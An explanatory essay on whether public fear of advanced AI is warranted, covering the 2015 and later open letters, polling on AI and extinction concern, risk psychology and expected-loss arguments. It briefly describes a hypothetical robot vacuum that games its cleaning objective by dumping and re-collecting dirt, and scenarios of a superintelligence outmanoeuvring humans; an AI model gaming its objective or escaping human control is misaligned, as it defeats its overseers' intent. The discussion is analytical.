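# Is public fear of advanced AI warranted, or does it distract from education and present harms?

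## How the dispute began and what each side claims

Since January 2015, computer scientists, philosophers and technology companies have argued publicly about whether people should fear advanced AI. The term here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, including systems not yet built. Some computer scientists think the fear is premature, distracts from the damage AI is already doing, and would mostly fade if people learned how computers work. Others answer that a danger this grave deserves attention long before it is near. Both camps include people who build AI for a living, so expert opinion alone cannot settle the dispute.

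The dispute took its present form over an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit that works on risks to humanity's survival. In the first days of January 2015, the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots recounts. About 70 researchers came, and the organisers invited no reporters, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute released the letter on 11 January, and Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, summarised it as a call to study how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable.

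The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is mostly optimistic in tone. It lists recent successes in speech recognition, translation and self-driving cars, and the signatories thought AI might one day help to eradicate disease and poverty. Their only request was for "expanded research" to keep increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The letter's strongest warning is a mention of "potential pitfalls". More than 11,000 people eventually signed, among them Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of modern neural networks. Reporters paid more attention to two other signatories, the businessman Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

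*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) sets out the research agenda behind the letter. It begins with near-term questions about which jobs automation will take and in what order, who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and how AI surveillance affects privacy. Part of the technical agenda concerns machines that follow their instructions too literally. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will repeatedly dump the same dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The paper turns to systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks only after several pages. The same kind of mistake could do far more harm in those systems.

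Reporters described the open letter differently. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, a report for the technology site CNET, Statt (2015) opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though one still decades away. Gizmodo ran the headline *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans*. The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* is fairly sober below the headline, but the headline is wrong, because the signatories had asked for more research of a particular kind and had not pledged to rein in anything.

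Press coverage of the letter annoyed many computer scientists. Bart Selman, a Cornell professor who had contributed to the letter, told Popular Science that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us" and that the researchers had been trying to explain this to the press. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took the danger seriously but was just as annoyed. In *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), he complained that journalists had made the letter "apocalyptic" within a day.

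The complaint that reporters misdescribed the letter is fair, but it somewhat understates how much the people behind the letter worried about catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute existed to prevent catastrophes, and the research agenda includes pages on losing control of very capable machines. On 15 January Musk announced $10 million for the research the signatories wanted, and spoke of scenarios in which human civilisation does not recover. Popular Science then updated its attack on the press to concede that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

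### The basic terms

Most of the dispute arose from the word superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Advanced AI, by contrast, only has to match people. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea of superintelligence to a wide public with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three stages. First, people build faster computers and better software at an increasing pace. Next, somebody makes a program as intelligent as a person, and it improves itself repeatedly, faster each time. Finally, a single superintelligence outmanoeuvres everybody. *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*, by the computer scientist Littman, summarises these stages, accepting the first but rejecting the second.

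The middle of that story is the intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that AI able to improve AI would set off very rapid growth in capability. Researchers had doubts about it well before 2015. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008–09. Russell and colleagues quote the panel as reporting "overall skepticism" about an explosion, though its members shared a sense that more research on how complex systems behave would be valuable.

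An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Musk's scenario, in which civilisation never recovers, would count even if some people survived. Such a risk does not require an intelligence explosion. AI that drew far ahead of people over fifty years might be just as hard to control, though people would have more time to notice. Refuting the intelligence explosion would therefore rule out the fastest route to the danger but not the slower ones.

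Present harms are the damage that AI does now or is about to do, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss and harm to children. AI literacy is knowing enough about how AI works, and what it can and cannot do, to judge claims about it, which takes much less knowledge than a computer science degree. Alarm means public warnings that advanced AI may be catastrophic. It differs from the fear people feel, because scientists' warnings may not frighten the public, and people can become frightened for other reasons, such as watching a film.

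### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about fear of AI usually contain some mixture of these:

1. Prematurity: the danger from advanced AI is too distant to worry about.
2. Distraction: worrying about it takes attention away from more urgent matters.
3. Ignorance: the fear comes from not understanding computers, and education would correct it.
4. Early attention: it is prudent to work on the risk before it is close or certain.

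Critics of the alarm over advanced AI tend to argue all at once that it is premature, that it distracts from education and present harms, and that it comes from ignorance. Defenders tend to answer all three claims by arguing that the risks deserve early attention. But the claims are about different things, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

Whether worry about superintelligence displaces worry about present harms depends on editors, funders and legislators, so a forecast of machine intelligence can't settle it. If superintelligence is a century away, a few researchers studying it with Musk's money might still take nothing from anyone who works on biased hiring software. If it is five years away, attention to it could still crowd out attention to the hiring software, since newspapers have limited front-page space, although in that case the crowding out might be worth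 it.

The charge of ignorance is also a separate issue. Tegmark put "AI worriers don't understand how computers work" on a list of bad arguments, and reported that the researchers in Puerto Rico laughed hard at it. Their laughter is weak evidence, since they were at a conference on AI safety. Still, Russell co-wrote a widely used AI textbook and, with Allan Dafoe, MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, so ignorance cannot fully explain fear among experts. It might well explain much of the fear among everybody else, but that would not show whether the danger is real. Someone who fears AI because of the Terminator films may be afraid of a real thing for a bad reason, and education could correct the reason without removing the fear.

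The claim that alarm about AI is premature conflicts with the case for early attention only if it means the danger is too distant to justify any effort now. Most people who call the alarm premature seem to mean something weaker, that the danger is too distant for the public to worry about, which still allows for plenty of research. Early research could also prove useless even if the danger is real and near, because people may not be able to learn much about systems that do not exist yet.

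Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Australia, signed the letter but wrote in The Conversation that month that AI able to threaten society was probably 30 or 40 years off, adding that researchers had been predicting 30 or 40 years for the last 30 or 40 years. Walsh considered climate change and the effect of automation on work more pressing, but also thought the debates about AI should start now. These views are consistent. Walsh and Tegmark differed about how excited to get, but they roughly agreed about the date. Tegmark reported that most of the AI researchers at the conference put the odds of human-level machines "during our lifetime" above 50%, and 30 or 40 years is within the lifetime of many of the people involved.

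Walsh later took a harder line, calling Musk's 2017 warning to American governors about AI "alarmist" in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. Most of the 300 researchers in Walsh's own survey expected human-level machines to take at least another 50 years, so Walsh saw no need for immediate attention to the problem. Yet Walsh also gave as a reason for calm that "a healthy research community" was already working on safeguards. That reassurance depends on some researchers giving the problem early attention.

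Other signatories also held middle positions. *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015) reported that Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thought the realistic risks were basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks, but still welcomed Musk's money for safety research. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, became one of the best-known critics of the alarm, but he told Inverse that Bostrom's long-term investigations have merit. He objected to wild speculation that distracts from pressing issues, which suggests he opposed the way people talked about AI risk in public more than the research on it.

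### From a research agenda to warnings of extinction

In 2015, sceptics complained that the press had attributed a prediction to researchers who had not made it. That complaint became harder to defend as the warnings became shorter and blunter. At the end of 2015, the head of an American technology think tank was already accusing the safety researchers of "Luddite-induced paranoia". *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015) called the charge "rather bizarre", given that the accused included leading AI researchers.

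In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a second letter, this time calling on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). They argued that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies and could do so again. More than 30,000 people signed, but the industry went on training larger models.

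Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose own work the letter cited. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes one of them, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The linguist Emily Bender, quoted by NDTV, wrote that the risks were never about AI being "too powerful" but always about the "concentration of power in the hands of people". Unlike Walsh's objection, this one does not depend on whether or when superintelligence arrives.

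The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed. LeCun, who had been on the 2015 list with them, did not. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called the statement a "coming out". Critics in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* called it "self-serving hype". Hendrycks responded to the distraction hypothesis by saying that societies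 can manage more than one risk at a time.

That July more than 1,370 business founders, executives and academics signed a British letter against "A.I. doom", insisting that AI was not an existential threat. Fortune (2023) reported that they also asked for professional standards, international collaboration and strong regulation. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than a pause and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. That statement has more than 134,000 signatures.

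The most recent round began in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Others then spoke up, including Paul Christiano, who had signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student and now saw a meaningful risk; a senior Pentagon official rejected the warning (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). The middle position now has supporters in computer security. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction*, interviewed specialists who regard AI systems breaking into real networks as a faster version of a problem they already know how to fight. One of them, Artem Dinaburg of the firm Trail of Bits, would not predict the future and admitted that aligning AI's goals with people's looks much harder than securing a network. Dinaburg would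 still start with network security, because people can do something about it now.

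## What the public fears about AI

Most Americans are worried about AI, and when pollsters ask about human extinction, most say they are worried about that too. But very few put AI among the issues that matter most to them, and the harms they expect are mainly to privacy, children and jobs. So people can cite respectable polls to argue either that the public is terrified of superintelligence or that it barely cares.

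Polls on AI vary a lot in quality. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by the research site Our World in Data, compares five American surveys and includes only those that recruit people at random. Opt-in online panels, which anyone can join, can be very inaccurate. In one opt-in poll Roser cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample, 3% agreed.

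In all five surveys more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended on the answers offered. In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. In March, Quinnipiac University had asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm. 55% said more harm and 34% said more good, and the positive share was probably larger than Pew's because the question had no middle answer.

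*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, best shows what people fear about AI because it asked about 13 areas of life separately. The center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. In the summer, 39% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years and 18% expected a positive one. Personal privacy and data security worried people most, with 69% expecting a negative impact, followed by children's safety online (61%), jobs (58%) and the accuracy of online news and information (51%). Medical research was the only area where more people expected good (57%) than harm (16%). Human extinction was not one of the 13 areas, so the ranking can't show whether people fear it more or less than the harms listed.

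The pace of AI development also worries people. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran on 24–28 September 2026. 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too fast (76% to 54%). People can have very different reasons for that answer. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry was a round-the-clock train of self-driving trucks on the interstate. But about eight in ten poll respondents also said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, which suggests that public concern extends beyond jobs.

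The main recent poll on extinction is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the respondents, 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The pollsters questioned 1,202 people, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026).

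Of the same respondents, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Both results can hold if many people worry about both dangers but consider other people the bigger one. Few Americans seem to want AI stopped for good. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Given four options for what the companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety.

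### Stated concern and salience

The concern people state when asked about an issue is different from salience, which is how much the issue matters to them unprompted. A poll question that mentions human survival prompts people to think about it, so their answers can't show its salience.

In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters, which the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Exactly 25% said extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

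Differences in wording explain most of the gap between the two polls. Quinnipiac's question included both "could" and "potentially", so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred can honestly be somewhat concerned, much as people are about house fires. Jain's first question asked whether extinction was likely, which is a far stronger claim, and 27% agreed. Jain's second question didn't mention extinction and measured concern about AI against everything else voters care about. Most Americans are therefore concerned about extinction from AI when somebody raises the possibility, but few give it priority without a reminder. The polls also differ in date and in whom they sampled, but a gap between 73% and 6% is much too big for those differences to explain.

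YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 45% were not. The question names no particular technology and uses "will cause" where Quinnipiac's uses "could potentially threaten". YouGov also relies on an opt-in panel, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the wording.

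The phrase "don't care" in Jain's title is somewhat overstated, because it covers even a voter who ranks AI third, behind the cost of living and health care. Voters may also care about AI but doubt that any candidate would act on it. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle it well. Jain's poll also came before the warnings of September 2026, so the 6% may have risen since.

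Other evidence also suggests that AI is a low priority for the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but majorities were worried about its effects on jobs (57%) and human relationships (60%).

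People also expect AI to hurt others more than themselves, which may be one reason it ranks so low. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports a wider gap for generative AI, which produces text and images. In that survey, 40% thought it very or extremely risky for society, 32% for the average American and 23% for themselves. Nobody can coherently expect extinction to happen only to other people, but many people may still group it with other bad things that happen to society.

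The Annenberg surveys show that opinion can change much faster on an issue close to home. In the four months between the two waves, the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error, while opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. A data center is noisy, uses electricity and has a specific location, and residents can object to it at a meeting.

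People can believe that extinction is likely without feeling afraid, and can also be afraid without believing it is likely. Quinnipiac's word "concerned" covers both belief and fear, but other surveys ask about them separately. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, uses data from an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. In the poll, 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year before, and 52% said that the products make them nervous, up from 50%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have agreed with both statements. It isn't irrational to hold both views, just as many people value air travel but are nervous about flying.

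### Differences between countries

Pessimism about AI is largely American and, to a lesser degree, Western. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked. In the Ipsos data, respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of the respondents there were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. Enthusiasm elsewhere may not last. In India, the share of people who are nervous rose by 14 points in one year, the largest rise of any country, while the share who are excited rose by only 2.

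Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that most Americans think AI's impact on society today is mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive. The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, so Americans do not lack exposure to the technology. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future in the Gallup study, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West".

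Wealth alone is a poor explanation. Within the five Western countries that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people on lower incomes were more worried, the reverse of the pattern between countries. Trust may explain more. Stanford HAI reports that only 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the highest share was 81%, in Singapore. Expectations about work also differ. In the United States and Canada, 67% and 68% of people expected AI to eliminate jobs rather than create them, while more than 60% in Nigeria, Japan and Mexico expected the opposite. People who think their government will keep AI in check and that AI will bring them work have less to be nervous about. These are only correlations, however, and people may see less need for a competent regulator because they already like AI.

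All the international figures have two limitations. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than the general population, a problem that Stanford HAI raises about another survey in the same report. The questions were also about AI in general rather than human extinction, which an Indonesian who is excited about AI products might fear as much as an American does.

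### Why this risk frightens people

The standard account of why some dangers frighten people more than others comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who summarised it in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Slovic and colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on qualities such as whether those exposed can control the danger and whether science understands it. The qualities fell into two main groups. The first, dread, combines lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. The second, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. Dread influenced people's judgments more than unfamiliarity did. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people judged it and the more they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts judged risk mostly by how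 many people a hazard kills in a year. Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

Advanced AI would presumably score high on both scales too. It is catastrophic if it goes wrong, and ordinary people have little control over it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and respondents in the five-country survey described technological change as something that happens to them. Advanced AI is also unfamiliar, since some of it does not exist yet and even its builders do not fully understand how their current models work. A chatbot that helps with homework would score much lower on both scales. These scores are inferred from Slovic's list of qualities, not measured, but they fit what people say in polls, including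 their strong demand for regulation.

Public fear of advanced AI is not necessarily irrational. Critics of public opinion on nuclear power could cite annual deaths to argue that the public had overreacted, but nobody has a comparable statistic for an AI catastrophe that can happen only once. The public also doesn't seem to overestimate how fast AI is improving. Stanford HAI reports that where expert and public forecasts differ, the public usually expects slower progress.

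Slovic's account is also about what people say when shown a hazard on a list. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the same unfamiliarity makes it hard for people to engage with extinction at all, because nothing in their lives resembles it. Both can be right. Unfamiliarity would then raise the concern people state but lower the salience of the risk, which is roughly the combination in the American polls.

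Many computer scientists blame films for public fear of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues partly agree. They argue that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* gave audiences a way to picture losing control of machines, but also a distorted idea of the danger, full of killer robots and heroes. The argument is reasonable, but they don't measure how much fear the films cause. Timing also suggests that films aren't the main cause of recent worries. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) puts the share who are more concerned than excited at 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share rose to 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in 2026. *The Terminator* had been around since 1984, but it was around the start of 2023 that OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI was suddenly all over the news.

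News affects what people look up, but extinction has not drawn the most searches. Trippenbach and colleagues examined Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a low level in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher after reports in April 2023 about a Belgian man, in October 2024 about 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, and in August 2025 about 16-year-old Adam Raine. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the Raine story broke. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and only a rough guide to what people care about. People might also search less for extinction because the word needs no explaining.

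Warnings of catastrophe have not visibly changed the public's overall view of AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, and at the end of September, after weeks of warnings about rogue AI agents, 53% did. The warnings may well have raised fear of extinction in particular, but one poll result of 73% is not enough to show a rise.

People who use AI more often are less pessimistic about it. In the Annenberg summer wave, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of those who used it many times or almost every day. Familiarity may reduce fear, as Slovic's second scale would suggest, but people who dislike AI also avoid it, and this kind of survey cannot separate the two explanations.

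The more detailed answers cast doubt on the idea that using AI calms people's fears about it. Heavy users were far more hopeful than non-users about medical research and less gloomy about education, but they were about as worried about jobs and privacy, the areas that concern the public most. On jobs, 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected a negative impact. On privacy, the figures were 69% and 68%. Similarly, only 15% of adults under 30 had not used AI in the past month, compared with 34% of those 65 and over, yet 47% of the younger group and 30% of the older group expected AI to be bad for the country.

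National concern about AI hasn't fallen as chatbots have spread, which suggests that using them doesn't calm people much. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who use AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who never use it fell from 51% to 38%. Pew's measure of concern went from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a clearer change in a Gallup and Bentley University survey, where the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. None of these surveys tests whether chatbots change how much people fear extinction.

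### Which warnings move people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages about AI would make people act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed these to 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops respondents from rating every message highly.

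Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, which did well regardless of wording. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Existential risk came last overall and ranked worst or second-worst in most groups, though it came fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. The claim in the paper's abstract that it came last "across all demographics" is therefore slightly too strong.

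The ranking is informative, but the method limits what we can conclude from it. The scores are relative, so one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act, and a low score for existential risk doesn't show that such messages put people off. The test also didn't measure actions, such as signing a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so one odd message could distort the result. This happened with mental health, where a message about a good therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real lowered the score for the whole theme. The respondents came from online panels, with quotas and weighting to make them resemble the population, and they answered almost a year before the warnings of September 2026. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but they seldom connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

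Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on AI risk, and the others work for the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They believe that the existential risk is real, so they had no motive to make it look unimportant. They wanted a message that works, and they plan to win public support by talking about jobs and children. They would then turn that support into rules such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophes. They concede that the plan could stall at shallow measures such as age limits for chatbots.

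The finding that people show little interest in existential risk is firmer than Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation for it. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers with no link to their own experience, but they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI. Nuclear war is difficult to reconcile with this explanation, because it is as deadly as an AI catastrophe and almost as hard to imagine, yet the 1983 television film *The Day After* mobilised people against it. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the Second World War. If that is right, people's lack of interest in AI extinction has less to do with avoiding thoughts of death than with having no example to picture, and a serious AI accident could change it quickly.

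## What would make fear of advanced AI warranted

Fear of AI is warranted if it fits the evidence about how likely and how bad the danger is. Polls can show how many people are afraid, but not whether their fear is warranted. To judge that, people need some idea of the odds of an AI catastrophe and need to be clear about what they are asking.

### Belief, fear and spreading fear

The question of whether people should fear advanced AI could mean three things: whether there is good reason to believe the danger is real, whether fear is a fitting response to it, or whether spreading that fear would do any good.

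In their 2000 paper *The Moralistic Fallacy*, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson explained why the last two differ. On their view, fearing something partly means seeing it as dangerous, so fear fits when the thing is dangerous. Fear can fail to fit in its shape, as when someone fears a harmless grass snake, or in its size, as when someone is terrified of a wasp. The moralistic fallacy is to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit because feeling it would be wrong or unwise. For example, it would be a mistake to conclude that a cruel joke isn't funny just because nobody ought to laugh at it.

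If a fire starts backstage in a packed theatre and only an usher sees it, the danger is real and fear would fit it. But if the usher screams, people may die in the rush for the doors, so it is probably better to announce a technical fault and ask everyone to leave. Conversely, spreading fear can help even when the fear doesn't fit. Parents who live beside a canal might tell their toddler that a monster lives in it. There is no monster, but fear of it may save the toddler's life.

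The effects of public fear are therefore not evidence of how large the danger is, whether critics show that alarm does harm or campaigners point out that frightened voters get laws passed.

Whether fear is fitting in D'Arms and Jacobson's sense depends on the facts, and nobody knows whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. The fear therefore has to be judged by the available evidence. A person who mistakes a coiled rope in a dark shed for a snake is in no danger, but the fear is reasonable given what the person could see. Likewise, if advanced AI turns out to be harmless, that alone won't show that people in 2026 were wrong to fear it.

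### A small chance of an enormous loss

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone alive, about eight billion people. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, or 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million deaths. If another harm from AI is certain to kill one million people, its expected loss is one million deaths. On this calculation, the unlikely catastrophe is 80 times as bad as the certain harm, and it remains worse as long as its probability is above 1 in 8,000. Counting the people who would otherwise have been born later would make the gap bigger.

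Saying that AI probably won't kill everyone is therefore no answer to this argument, which already assumes a 99% chance that it won't.

The same 1% is a more ordinary risk for one person. The National Safety Council puts an American's lifetime odds of dying in a motor vehicle crash at roughly 1 in 95. Most Americans are not terrified of cars, but they wear seat belts and expect the government to set safety standards. A 1% chance of extinction might likewise warrant only moderate fear in each person but an enormous public effort, because extinction, unlike car crashes, would kill everyone at once. Expected losses are a better guide to how much a society should care than to how frightened anyone should feel. They also aren't enough to decide where to spend the next dollar, because a harm that is certain to happen may cost much less to prevent.

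The 1% is a guess, because nobody has observed other civilisations build advanced AI and counted how many survived. If the true figure is 0.001%, the expected loss falls to 80,000 deaths and the certain harm is worse, so the result shouldn't be treated as a measurement. But refusing to name a number doesn't get rid of the problem, because a government that ignores the risk is acting as if the number were very low. Grace makes this point in *FAQ*, a defence of a well-known survey of AI researchers, and calls policy decisions "big bets on guesses about the future". The calculation also needs less precision than it seems to, because the comparison depends on whether the chance is well above or well below 1 in 8,000, and the difference between 1% and 3% matters little.

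Another objection is that if vast losses count in full, tiny chances of them will dominate every choice. Nick Bostrom illustrated this in a 2009 paper called *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers Pascal a magical reward in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger raises the reward until even a minuscule chance of getting it makes handing over the wallet the better bet. Anyone who follows expected values without limit can be robbed in the same way. So some probabilities are presumably low enough to ignore, though philosophers don't agree on where the threshold is.

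A 1% chance of extinction seems too high to dismiss as Pascal's mugging, in which a huge possible loss is used to justify acting on a minuscule probability. American aviation rules require failures that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per hour of flight, and that standard isn't regarded as Pascal's mugging. The objection works against people who admit that the chance of extinction is minuscule and then rely on the size of the loss. People who think the chance is 1% or more aren't relying on a minuscule probability, so the argument with them depends on the evidence for their estimate.

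The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 2002 article *Probability Neglect* that when people fear a vivid, upsetting outcome, they react to the outcome and hardly notice its odds. He drew partly on an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid various risks. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, which is sensible. To avoid a painful electric shock, the typical participant would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and only $10 when it was 99%.

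Extinction is more upsetting than an electric shock. If people neglect its probability as they do a shock's, the 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival might have said much the same whether the chance was one in ten or one in ten thousand. Their fear would then match the risk only by luck. This criticism doesn't apply to the expected-loss argument, which includes the odds explicitly. People can also treat a modest risk as zero when nothing brings it to mind, which would fit Jain's finding that only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues.

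### What researchers think the odds are

The best-known estimate comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random:

- 1,321 people estimated the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.
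- 661 people estimated the chance that this happens because humans are unable to control advanced AI. The median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%.
- 655 people estimated the chance that AI advances cause it within the next 100 years. The median was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

The means are so much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

These answers are not quite consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median was twice as high. Nobody contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version of the question, but a group with carefully considered views would not have answered like this. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their respondents' forecasts of when machines would outperform people at everything also differed by about 70 years depending on whether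 the question was about "tasks" or "occupations".

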